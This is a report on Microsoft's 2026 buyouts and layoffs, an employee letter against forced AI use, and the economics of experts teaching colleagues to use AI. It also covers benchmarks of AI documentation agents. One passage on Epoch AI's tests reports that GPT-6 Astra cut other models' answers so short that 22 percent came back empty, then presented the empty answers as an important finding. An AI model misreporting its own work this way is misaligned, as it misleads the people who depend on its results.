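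The letter's demands fall under three headings: no AI without workers' input and protections, no AI without protections for communities, and no trading away of environmental promises. The signatories want a say in how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and want it to stop rewarding or reprimanding workers based on their use of AI. They also want the company to end its work with US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. That last demand might deter some engineers who resent the AI rules from signing, and might be the main reason others sign.

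No direct reply from Microsoft has turned up. In an interview published on 16 November, Nadella said that AI would change team sizes and workflows and that the exit offer gave workers more choice, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026). Arshad reported that he has also said not every team has "got the memo" on AI. Unlike the signatories, who think Microsoft is pushing AI too hard, Nadella seems to think some teams are adopting it too slowly.

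### The rule that AI is "no longer optional"

The pressure that the signatories describe goes back at least to 2025, when a memo to Microsoft's developer division said that using AI was "no longer optional" and asked managers to consider AI use in performance reviews. Business Insider reported on the memo, and Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026) compares it with the letter's complaints. Vibes is a secondary source that needs some caution because the AI model Claude researched and wrote the page at Jukka Niiranen's request, and the page warns that automated research can be wrong.

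The memo only partly supports the complaint. It covered one division, and some teams were still considering whether to measure how much their staff used AI. The New York Times also saw a document in which Microsoft said it had reduced an employee's stock award partly because the employee had not consistently shown speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. This shows that reluctance to use AI can lower someone's pay at Microsoft, but not how often it does, or how much of this reduction was due to AI.

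Vibes found no independent evidence about the quality of the training. The session Williams was giving shows that at least some engineers received training, which is consistent with the complaint that there was too little of it.

It is not known whether the rule applied in Williams's part of the company. If it did, teaching engineers to use AI should have counted in her favour, so it is unlikely that Microsoft chose her for resisting the tools. Microsoft could still have eliminated her job in a reorganisation, however well she used AI.

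Some of the letter's wider claims have support elsewhere. The signatories claim, for example, that Microsoft's own research shows AI agents don't put users' safety first. In a paper with Microsoft co-authors, cited by Vibes, agents from several companies pursued unsafe or infeasible goals in about 81 percent of test tasks. The claim that job satisfaction fell as AI investment grew has less support, because Vibes found no survey that connects the two.

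Microsoft surveys its staff, and those results would be better evidence of morale than a letter. But Business Insider reported in June 2026 that the company had omitted from its main results a long-running question about whether employees felt they were getting a good deal and another about confidence in the leadership. Microsoft's head of employee listening replied that both questions were still part of a different survey. Engagement scores had risen in some areas, which doesn't contradict the letter, since a survey also reaches employees who would never sign a letter.

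### Accounts of the buyouts

The New York Times revealed the letter on 6 November in a report on the buyouts, which an Arkansas news site republished the next day. According to Vibes, the report relies on six anonymous employees and reactions at town-hall meetings. Employees told the newspaper that raises had been unusually small and that those who stayed would have to take on the work of those who left. In the week of the offer, Microsoft reported that its quarterly profit had risen 32 percent, to $36.6 billion.

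If the remaining staff have to absorb the work, AI has probably not yet made all of it unnecessary. That fits a savings target, or a bet on future tools, better than it fits AI having already replaced workers. However, the employees were talking about what would happen after the buyouts, and AI might let them take on the extra work. Their comments also concern teams that received the October offer, and the team Williams ran may not have been one of them.

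Few of the published accounts come from people who welcomed the buyout offer. The closest is a former employee's online post, collected in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026). The employee resigned in June after eight years at Microsoft, and thought anyone in the same position would have been laid off quickly or, with luck, lasted until the buyout. The employee blamed constant reorganisations for 18 unproductive months, described having almost nothing to do by the end, and had interviewed with two other teams without success.

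This seems to contradict the letter's complaint about heavy workloads, but a reorganisation can leave one team with too little to do and another with too much. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI, which shows that people at Microsoft had other reasons to be unhappy.

Tsai also quotes Dare Obasanjo, who wrote on Mastodon that a manager at Microsoft had advised a high performer to take a buyout, even though the employee had received twice the target bonus and stock award. The story is second-hand, and Obasanjo names nobody. If it is true, the choice to leave was less free than the word "voluntary" implies. Obasanjo also expects a company's best people to be the most likely to take a buyout, because they can find work elsewhere.

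### Three earlier layoffs

Several other Microsoft employees with long careers or AI expertise have made the news after being laid off. Details of three cases below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Brutal Layoffs Hit Software Engineers, Product Managers*, Business Today's *‘No one even told me personally’* (2025) and Kanchwala's *'This Ends My 37 Years At Microsoft'*.

| | Gabriela de Queiroz | Mike Kostersitz | Kevin LaChapelle |
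|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Role | Director of AI | Principal product manager lead, Azure | Vice-president, Xbox |
| Years at Microsoft | Unclear | 31 | 37 |
| How the news came | Not reported, but Microsoft asked her to stop work at once | A sudden meeting invitation, then an announcement to a large group | Not reported |
| Reason given for the round of cuts | Fewer managers; unrelated to performance | Simpler structures and fewer layers of management | Restructuring of Xbox |

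Kostersitz's case is the most like Williams's in how he got the news. His team had met a senior leader the day before, and everything had seemed normal. Nobody spoke to him personally, and he later said he would have expected his manager or a vice-president, after 31 years, to tell him what was going to happen and why.

Kostersitz's manager and two of his direct reports also lost their jobs. Layoffs at three adjacent levels look more like the removal of part of an organisation than like AI taking over one person's tasks. They also fit the stated focus of the May 2025 cuts, which Fortune (2025) reported was reducing the number of managers. Microsoft also wanted fewer product managers per engineer in some groups, according to IBTimes UK. Similar information about Williams's manager and writers would help explain her layoff, but none has been published.

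De Queiroz's layoff was ironic in the same way as Williams's, because she worked on AI at a company that was reorganising around it. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had helped Microsoft become a trusted name among AI startups, but "none of that makes you immune to restructuring". She didn't blame AI, and when she asked herself whether she had expected the layoff, she answered "Maybe". Her case shows that AI expertise doesn't guarantee a job at Microsoft. It is less useful for judging whether teaching colleagues puts an expert at risk, because nothing in the report suggests that she was teaching others to do her work.

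LaChapelle and Williams both worked at Microsoft for a long time, but their cases otherwise have little in common. LaChapelle joined as a software engineer in 1989 and later led the teams behind Xbox's cloud gaming and the program that lets newer consoles run older games. The reasons Microsoft gave for the Xbox cuts don't apply to Williams's job.

De Queiroz and LaChapelle, like Williams, wrote warmly about their colleagues in their farewell messages. It is hard to tell from these messages how they felt about the decision to lay them off, because future employers read such posts too. Kostersitz criticized Microsoft's treatment of him more openly in an interview published about six months after his layoff, though he was also grateful for his time there.

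### What the people affected can know

Employees can reliably describe how a company carries out layoffs, even without knowing its plans. Kostersitz can describe the invitation and the announcement, and de Queiroz can report that Microsoft told her to stop work and set an out-of-office message. She kept attending meetings for a while anyway, to finish what she could and say goodbye.

Kostersitz, who was 60, had not looked for a job in decades when he left Microsoft. A career adviser Microsoft provided suggested that he "de-age" his résumé by leaving out his jobs from the 1980s and 1990s. By November he had interviewed with several companies but had no job. He kept receiving Microsoft stock under a policy for people who leave at 55 or older with at least 15 consecutive years of service. Williams probably meets the service condition, but her age is not public.

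Like Williams, Kostersitz is a poor source on why he was laid off, since he complained that nobody had told him. Press reports about him repeat the reason Microsoft gave for the whole round, so his account doesn't independently confirm it. A colleague who attended the planning meetings would be a better source, as would budgets or organisation charts from before and after the cut.

The open letter has a similar limit. Its signatories know whether their managers press them to use AI and whether they have to correct its mistakes, but they are less able to judge whether the tools save time across Microsoft. Their fear of being replaced is better evidence about morale than about which jobs the company will cut.

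### Which stories become news

A manager who loses her job while teaching AI is more newsworthy than one who keeps it. Suppose 1,000 people at Microsoft regularly taught colleagues to use AI, and Microsoft laid off 2 percent of them, about the same share as in the whole company in July. There would be 20 stories like Williams's. If teaching AI halved the risk of being laid off, there would still be 10, enough to give readers the impression that teaching AI was risky. The 980 or 990 who kept their jobs would go unreported in either case.

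Farewell posts also tend to leave out people who change jobs inside the company. Coleman counted thousands of them in the year to July 2026, but someone who moves from one documentation team to another has little reason to post a goodbye. New hires are missing too. In Microsoft's *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025), a memo to staff, Nadella called it a "seeming incongruence" that the company was thriving and its headcount was "relatively unchanged" even though it had laid people off.

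Employees' published complaints about AI tools may also make discontent look more or less common than it is. Those who find AI useful have no reason to write an open letter about it, but those who dislike it may keep quiet if their managers count AI use in performance reviews.

Layoff rates would be better evidence than stories. Vibes cites a June 2026 Bloomberg headline about a Gallup finding that tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk. This points in the opposite direction from the Williams story, but it covers the whole industry and may not mean that using AI protects anyone. Workers who avoid AI may be concentrated in companies or occupations that were already shrinking. A person who uses AI is also in a different position from one who teaches a whole department to use it.

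## Tests of how much documentation work AI can do

AI can only have taken over work from Williams's team if it could do that work by September 2026. One of the closest tests, *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), came out that month. It gave AI agents documentation tasks from real open-source projects and scored the results by the standards an experienced technical writer would apply in a review. It also analysed the logs of 1,267 attempts, which helps show at what stage the agents go wrong.

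### How AI-assisted documentation works, and where errors enter

Documentation work starts with collecting the code, specifications and existing pages, which leave out anything nobody has written down. A human writer can ask an engineer what a feature is for, but an agent working only from files has to infer it. In one test, an agent correctly explained how to select an older version of a component in Strawberry, a programming library, but didn't explain that this lets users upgrade Strawberry while staying compatible with older software.

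*Reversa* (2026) cites research by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation made AI models worse at understanding code, while missing documentation didn't necessarily do so. A team with many outdated pages may therefore get worse drafts from AI than a team with missing pages.

Next, the software has to find the material relevant to the page. *DocAgent* (2025) describes a system that divides the work among several agents, including separate agents for reading code, searching for missing information, writing and verifying. The system documents the basic parts of a program before the parts that depend on them, so it doesn't have to take in the whole program at once.

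The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often started writing before they had searched enough, which seems to have been their main weakness. In 33 percent of attempts, the agent never looked at the decisive evidence, such as the code that controls the feature, and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30 percent, it edited the first suitable page it found and missed others that the change affected. The size of the documentation made no clear difference to the scores.

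Only 6 percent of the drafts contained fabricated content, such as a command that doesn't exist, but 37 percent described a real feature incorrectly. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing applications on groups of servers, uses a new method by default for both installations and upgrades, but applications first installed with version 3 keep the old method unless the user switches. Even more drafts, 46 percent, left out something the reader needed to finish the task, such as a step or a way to recover from a mistake.

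The next step after drafting is to check the text against the product. Software can run code samples automatically, and a second AI can look for faults. According to *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (2026), AI models reliably recognised simple aspects of a document's quality but were limited in judging more complex relationships. That study involved few projects and experts, and the technology has since advanced. An AI checker may also miss the same things as the AI writer, especially if both rely on the same incomplete material.

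A person then reviews the draft. According to an undated Microsoft page about Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation website, an author using AI plans the article, has the AI generate part of it, revises the result and writes the rest. The author must also test all AI-generated code before publication, by hand or with an automated process. Articles with AI-generated content carry a notice at the end. NetApp, a data storage company, forbids publishing AI-generated documentation that a human has not verified.

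Microsoft's page shows how the company says it divides the work, though nothing links the page to the course Williams was teaching. The rules require an author but don't specify that it must be a technical writer. An engineer who had learned to plan, review and test a page could presumably do the job. Review can also fail, because a busy reader may trust fluent text. The Helm mistake would have been easy to miss, since the same draft explained the rule correctly further down.

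The last stage is updating pages when the code changes, which begins with deciding whether an update is necessary. One of Microsoft's software projects requires an update when a change affects "what users read, follow, or depend on", such as a new setting or an extra installation step. An agent may ignore a change that users will notice, or needlessly lengthen the documentation with a page about internal details.

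### How the agents scored

Liu and colleagues built 292 tasks, of which 205 called for a change to the documentation and 87 for no change. For some tasks, they took code changes that programmers had published with documentation, removed the documentation, and gave the agent only the code change and a short description. Other tasks started from a documentation gap that users had reported. Agents got one attempt at each task and had no internet access, because in an earlier version of the test many had found the original change online.

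The researchers used AI models to write criteria for each task, and compared some of the lists with criteria written by the projects' maintainers. A draft earned a point for each requirement it met and lost one for each forbidden error, such as an unsafe instruction. A critical mistake capped the draft's score at 60 out of 100. An AI model scored the drafts, and in a separate check it agreed with human judgments on 310 of 330 criteria.

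The overall score combines the average quality of the drafts, *D*, with the share of unnecessary updates the agent correctly declined to make, *N*:

overall score = 2*DN* / (*D* + *N*).

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a low score to an agent that does badly at either task. The highest scorer, Qwen3.8 Max, had *D* = 34.1 and *N* = 77.1, for a combined score of 47.3. The results below are for 117 tasks that the researchers kept private.

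| Agent's model | Overall score | Average quality where an update was needed | Unneeded updates correctly declined | Needed updates delivered without a critical defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.6% | 39.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 82.9% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 85.7% | 24.4% |
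| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 28.6% | 36.6% |

The last column matters most to a documentation team. Even the best agent on that measure produced a draft without a critical defect only 39 percent of the time, so someone who knew the product had to review every draft.

Unnecessary updates would be a bigger nuisance in practice than the table suggests, because for every routine code change that needs new documentation, about six don't. Out of 700 changes, 100 would need an update. At the rates in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol would write 95 of the needed updates and about 308 unneeded ones. Claude Opus 4.8 would write 79 of the needed updates and 86 unneeded ones. The real number of unneeded updates would probably be lower, because the researchers left out some of the easiest cases, such as pure reorganisations of code. A person could also decide which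 changes to send to the agent.

Two examples show how much the quality varied. GLM 5.2 scored 92.3 on a guide to combining test results from several computers, missing only a minor warning among the researchers' published criteria. The request had spelled out what the guide needed to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.4 when it documented a new type of data in Jujutsu, a tool for tracking versions of code, where it had to work out from the code what had changed for users. It described the new type correctly but left an old entry in place and didn't mention that some conversions fail. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that AI drafts better when someone has already decided what a page needs to cover.

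The researchers' lists were stricter than the maintainers' lists, which included only about 60 percent of the researchers' criteria. A human-written page might therefore lose points too, and a score of 47 does not mean that AI can do 47 percent of a writer's job. Two of the authors are affiliated with Promptless, which builds documentation agents and could benefit if general-purpose agents look inadequate.

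The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026 either. Claude Fable 5 did about twice as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on freelance projects, as described below, and may well have been better at documentation too. So the scores are best read as a lower limit on what AI could do when Williams lost her job.

### Whether AI saves time and helps readers

In a study published in 2023 by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals did short writing tasks suited to their occupations. A randomly chosen half could use the chatbot ChatGPT, which cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the graded quality by 18 percent. The participants did not have to work out how a piece of software behaved or test instructions in it, so the result applies more to drafting than to documentation as a whole. The experiment also took place well before AI agents could search a code repository,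 and its models are several generations out of date.

Few tests of software documentation measure whether readers can complete the task they opened it for. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) uses AI models to judge how truthful and helpful AI-written descriptions of code from 20 projects are. For *CIAO* (2026), 22 people reviewed AI-written overviews of their own software. Most were researchers, and only two were software developers by occupation. They could spot errors, but because they had written the code, their reviews are weak evidence of how well the overviews would serve readers who had never seen it.

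*Restructure This* (2026) comes closer to testing whether readers succeed. Participants tried to complete three tasks for newcomers to a software project. One group used documents that AI had restructured, and the other used the ordinary documentation and could consult ChatGPT. Such studies need many participants because people differ greatly in how fast they learn. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) had only 11 people in its user study, too few to show statistically significant differences on some measures.

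This gap matters for a company deciding how many writers it needs. Managers can see immediately that AI produces pages faster. If the pages are worse, the problems appear later and elsewhere, such as in more calls to customer support, and managers may not connect them with the documentation.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid remote work AI can do, using 240 projects, most of them from freelancers. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

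By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the progress came from a better set-up, which gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for the new model, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

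Most of these projects don't resemble documentation. They include animations, floor plans, music and product designs, and many early failures were problems such as corrupted files or videos that were far too short. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many such projects, so they would have learned little about progress from including them. Even in 2025, AI did well at report writing. On that evidence, the index understates how much writing AI can do.

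The index also leaves out things that make documentation hard. It excludes work that requires a team or contact with the client, and every brief contains all the information the agent needs. A technical writer often starts with an incomplete description and has to find out who knows the rest. The index is therefore more useful for judging how fast AI is improving than for estimating how much of Williams's work it could do.

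Fable 5.2's result came after Williams's layoff, so it isn't evidence that AI was already doing her team's work in September. But someone planning a budget that summer could have seen the best score rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year and expected it to keep climbing. The November result would have proved them right about the trend, though not necessarily about documentation. Such rapid progress makes it more plausible that companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do.

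In another test, staff at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI, gave six models 11 tasks from their daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that the institute would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as an important finding about those models.

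The institute did hand over one task to AI, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models the institute tested in November, including those two, met its standard for employees. The institute's tasks are closer to an employee's work than most of the freelance projects, because the models had to gather context and follow a particular organisation's habits. Both kinds of test can be right, since a client may accept a finished project that an employer with its own house style would send back.

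### A worked example: hours and jobs

By September 2026, AI could do much of the drafting, but someone still had to check the result. How many writers a company needs depends on how long the checking takes and who does the drafting.

In an invented example, a guide takes a writer 10 hours: 2 to learn about the feature, 5 to draft and 3 to check. With AI, drafting takes 1 hour, but checking rises to 4 because the writer didn't write the text and has to look for unfamiliar mistakes. Alternatively, engineers draft the guide with AI and the writer only checks it. The table assumes a team of ten writers who each work 40 hours a week on guides.

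| | Without AI | Writer drafts with AI | Engineer drafts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's hours learning | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Writer's hours drafting | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Writer's hours checking | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total writer's hours per guide | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Guides the team can finish each week | 40 | 57 | 100 |
| Writers needed for 40 guides a week | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Growth in output that keeps all ten busy | None | 43% | 150% |

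The last row comes from dividing the old hours by the new ones. In the second column, 10 ÷ 7 is about 1.43, so the company must want 43 percent more guides to keep all ten writers employed. If engineers do the drafting, 10 ÷ 4 is 2.5, so output must grow by 150 percent.

A company with a long list of missing pages might well want 43 percent more guides. Microsoft says AI lets it offer more examples, in more programming languages, and cover new uses of its products faster. Growth of 150 percent seems harder to sustain, because products have only so many features and someone has to maintain every page. Teaching engineers to write documentation, as Williams was doing, could therefore reduce the need for writers much more than giving writers AI.

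The company saves fewer hours of work than the writers lose. If an engineer spends an hour on the draft, the guide takes 5 hours of staff time in total, one more than the table shows. Engineers may also be paid more than writers, or have more urgent work. If they neglect the documentation, the writer may have to do the learning and drafting after all.

The result also depends heavily on the quality of the drafts. Suppose a draft without critical defects takes 3 hours to check and a defective one takes 5. With the 39 percent of clean drafts that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved, checking would take an average of

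0.39 × 3 + 0.61 × 5 = 4.2 hours,

which is close to the 4 hours in the example. If every draft were clean, a writer using AI would need 6 hours per guide, and output would have to grow by 67 percent to keep everyone busy. If checking took 7 hours, AI would save the writer no time at all.

Fewer writers also need fewer managers. A department of forty writers in teams of eight has five managers. If it wants no more guides than before, it would need three or four managers with writers drafting with AI, or two with engineers drafting with AI instead.

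### From writing a page to managing the writers

No test described here gave AI a manager's job. Liu and colleagues excluded writing a product's documentation from scratch and open-ended redesigns of how it is organised. The Remote Labor Index leaves out project management. An agent could do very well on either test without showing that it can notice when a new writer needs help or persuade a busy engineer to explain a feature.

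Someone also has to decide what counts as good documentation, and the maintainers who helped with the documentation test disagreed about this. One preferred pages that contain everything the reader needs, while another wanted pages that introduce detail gradually. Both preferences are reasonable, but a company that mixes them at random will confuse its readers. Writing down the criteria for a single task took a maintainer between half an hour and an hour. AI proposed criteria in that study, but people still had to choose between reasonable standards and take responsibility for the choice.

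Ferri Benedetti (2026), in *Letter to a junior technical writer*, argues that writing was always the easy part of documentation. In this view, even the best models need good context, templates and style guides, so the technical writer's job becomes designing the documentation and guiding AI. Ferri Benedetti loves the profession and wants young people to keep joining it, which may make the letter more hopeful than the job market warrants. But the argument fits the test results, in which agents often failed because they didn't understand what the reader was trying to do.

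The person who sets the standards could still lose their job. AI can keep following a style guide or templates after their author has left the company, and engineers keep what they learned in a course. The company may not notice what it has lost until the product changes so much that the old instructions stop working.

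## What an expert gains and loses by teaching others to use AI

A company that lays off an expert loses whatever only that person knew. Teaching colleagues or writing good instructions for an AI agent reduces that loss, which makes the expert easier to do without later but more useful in the meantime. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how fast the knowledge goes out of date and whether the company wants more of the work.

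### Skills that only one company will pay for

The economist Gary Becker divided what people learn at work into general and specific skills. General training is useful at many firms besides the one that provides it. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1994) gives the example of a doctor who trains at one hospital and can use the skills at another. Specific training raises a worker's productivity mainly at the firm that provides it.

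Writing and managing people are general skills, but someone who documents the same company's products for 24 years also learns things that are of little use to another employer, such as which engineer can explain an odd setting, why an old page contains a strange warning, and how to get a correction out before a release.

The distinction affects who pays for training. If many firms value a skill equally, competition pushes the trained worker's wage up by the skill's full value, and the firm that did the training gets nothing back. In Becker's model the trainee therefore pays, by accepting a lower wage at first:

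wage during training = what the worker could have produced − cost of the training.

When workers learn skills that are useful mainly at one firm, they and the firm tend to share the cost of the training and the gain from it. The worker later earns more than other firms would offer, but less than the work is worth to the employer. Both lose if they part, which normally gives long-serving employees some protection from layoffs.

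By this logic, the engineers in Williams's session should have paid for the training themselves, because they could write documentation with AI at any software company. Acemoglu and Pischke's *Beyond Becker* argues that firms do pay for general training when competition for workers is imperfect. An engineer who can't easily change jobs may become more productive without getting a matching raise, and the employer keeps the difference. Microsoft could also have gained in a way that Becker's model leaves out, by saving on technical writers' salaries if engineers took over some of their pages.

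### How recorded knowledge weakens an expert's position

Employers tried to capture workers' knowledge long before AI. In the early 20th century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks onto American factory floors to record how people worked, according to The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026). AI makes this easier because it can learn from examples of good work, even when nobody can state the rules behind them.

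*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models how training an AI system on records of a worker's past work affects pay. In the model, the company can use the system to produce something even if the worker's post is empty, so it can bargain harder.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an expert's work is worth *Y* = $300,000 a year to the company, the expert could earn *W* = $150,000 elsewhere, and the company would still get output worth *A* if the post were vacant. If the two sides split the gain from working together equally,

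wage = *W* + ½(*Y* − *A* − *W*).

If the company has no substitute for the expert, *A* is zero and it pays $225,000. If AI and newly trained colleagues can produce $100,000 worth of the expert's output, the wage falls to $175,000. Once they can produce more than $150,000 worth, which is half the expert's output, the company does better without the expert, as long as the substitutes cost little. Companies seldom cut the salaries of people who stay, so in practice the expert may get small raises and then be laid off.

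Press reports describe Williams teaching people rather than training an AI on her knowledge, but the same materials can serve both purposes. According to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026), a refined prompt contains judgment specific to a role, a library of examples preserves standards of quality, and an agent's memory carries decisions from one session to the next. Engineers can take what they learned to another company, but the prompts and examples stay on systems the employer controls.

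An expert may have good reasons to help anyway. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies pay experts well to check AI's output, and each correction removes some of the uncertainty that made the experts necessary. An expert who expects their knowledge to lose its value soon is better off selling it now. Refusing would help only if other experts refused too.

### When teaching makes an expert more valuable

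Recorded knowledge goes out of date, which is the best argument that a company still needs the experts who supplied it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm whose recorded knowledge can grow only while senior staff are there to add to it. After they leave, the usable amount shrinks as products and regulations change. If a quarter of it went out of date each year, only 42 percent would still be current after three years. Intune and Purview keep changing, so Microsoft would need someone to update what Williams's team knew, though one senior person might be able to do that for several teams.

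Teaching can also create work for the teacher. Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI can extend the reach and value of human expertise by letting more people take on decisions that a small elite now makes. An engineer who can now write a decent help page benefits from this, but it is less clear that the technical writer who used to write it does.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes technology that levels expertise from technology that creates new tasks, and concludes that only the second kind is unambiguously good for workers. Williams's session had elements of both, since it spread her profession's skills to engineers and running it was a new task.

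If 2,000 engineers needed a 90-minute introduction to using AI and 25 could attend at a time, one person could teach all 80 sessions in 120 hours, or three full weeks. Checking what the engineers write continues for as long as the product changes, so an expert who moves from teaching to checking is in a safer position than one who only teaches the introduction.

### The customer-support study

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of how AI spreads expertise, examined 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a large American seller of business software. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's documentation, and the agents could ignore it.

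The company gave 1,636 of its agents access to the assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The rollout was gradual, partly because only two people ran the three-hour introductory sessions. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' performance changed after they got the assistant with how it changed over the same months for agents without it.

On average, agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth had no significant change in productivity and a small decline in quality. New agents benefited most, and after two months with AI they did as well as agents who had worked there for more than six months without it.

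The researchers think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. Its developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training it. Weaker agents began to write more like strong ones, with the similarity of their texts rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still worked faster than before they got it. They seem to have learned something, though outages were rare and these estimates are noisy. The best agents gained little, presumably because the assistant mostly suggested what they already did.

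Novices got most of the benefit from the examples that experts supplied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer working hours, but they had no data on whether the company had cut jobs. They also point out that top agents had become more valuable to the company in one respect, because their conversations now trained the AI, and suggest paying people for that contribution.

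The result applies only partly to documentation. Good help pages share features that a tool could copy from the best writers, such as a clear order of steps and a warning in the right place. But the support company knew which chats had solved the customer's problem, while documentation teams rarely know which pages did. Its product was also fairly stable, and the researchers warn that AI could promote outdated practices where products change quickly.

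Another difference is that Williams taught people from a different profession. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. In its field experiment, professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. If the same holds for engineers who write documentation, a technical writer's skill becomes less scarce, even if the writer is still better at it.

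### Do experts always gain less?

An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had even less favourable results for experts. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Technical support for small businesses | After-sales service for shoppers |
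| How agents got the assistant | Gradually, as training places allowed | At random |
| Average effect | More issues resolved per hour, customer satisfaction unchanged | Faster chats and better ratings, but no fewer customers returning with the same problem |
| Weakest agents | Largest gains | Largest gains |
| Strongest agents | Little change in productivity, slightly lower quality | Lower ratings and more customers returning |

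The best agents at Alibaba don't seem to have relied on the AI too much, since they used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues think the AI disrupted these agents' routines. They handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each one. A technical writer doesn't serve several live customers at once, so this problem may not arise in documentation.

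A third experiment, summarised in HCL Review's podcast episode *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), was more encouraging for specialists. In the trial, 316 employees in 42 teams used an AI system that drew on their company's own knowledge. Colleagues turned to specialists more often than before, although generalists had the larger productivity gains. This fits the idea that people who know the company's products well become more important when everyone can produce a first draft. However, the people who set budgets may not notice that colleagues rely more on specialists.

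None of these experiments measured whether teaching AI skills to colleagues changes the teacher's own risk of a layoff.

### What a layoff costs a long-serving employee

An expert deciding how much to teach also has to consider how bad losing the job would be. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) provides the classic estimate, using Pennsylvania workers' earnings records combined with information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings per year in the long term. Their losses began before they left and depended only slightly on age or sex.

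Even laid-off workers who found jobs at similar firms lost a lot of earnings, so Jacobson and colleagues suspected that something about the old employment relationship had been valuable. Becker's specific skills are one obvious explanation. Another is that some employers pay more than others for the same worker. Later research suggests that these pay differences explain about half of the losses of people laid off by manufacturers, but less than half for displaced American workers in general.

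Five years after losing their jobs in the Great Recession, workers in Washington state were earning 16 percent less than comparable people in stable jobs.

Severance covers part of such a loss. Microsoft's October exit offer would give someone with 24 years of service 48 weeks' pay, or 96 weeks' pay at higher levels. If earnings fell by 25 percent, 48 weeks' pay would make up for about 3.7 years of the loss, and 96 weeks' pay for about 7.4 years. It is unknown whether Williams received these terms.

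The Pennsylvania figure may be too pessimistic for a software manager. It describes people who left struggling employers, often in places where many others were looking for work at the same time. Microsoft is very profitable, and a manager of technical writers can look for work in many industries and sometimes do it remotely. But Microsoft pays well, partly in stock, so a former employee may lose more income. If AI is reducing the need for writers, demand for documentation managers may also be shrinking everywhere at once, which would put Williams in a position closer to a laid-off steelworker's than her industry suggests.

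### Why experts may keep what they know to themselves

An expert with that much to lose has a reason to withhold knowledge. Cullen and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with 1,039 employed Americans. More than 80 percent said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer had not recorded. Half the participants watched a two-minute video about AI at work. The others watched a similar video that also explained that employers can train AI on records of what employees do. The explanation increased self-reported unwillingness to share knowledge by 35 percent.

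People don't always do what they say in surveys, so a later version of the study put money at stake. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41 percent of those who saw the explanation turned down $10 for the right to use their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of the others. Survey answers are very different from 24 years of product knowledge, but the participants earned money from surveys and were giving up real income.

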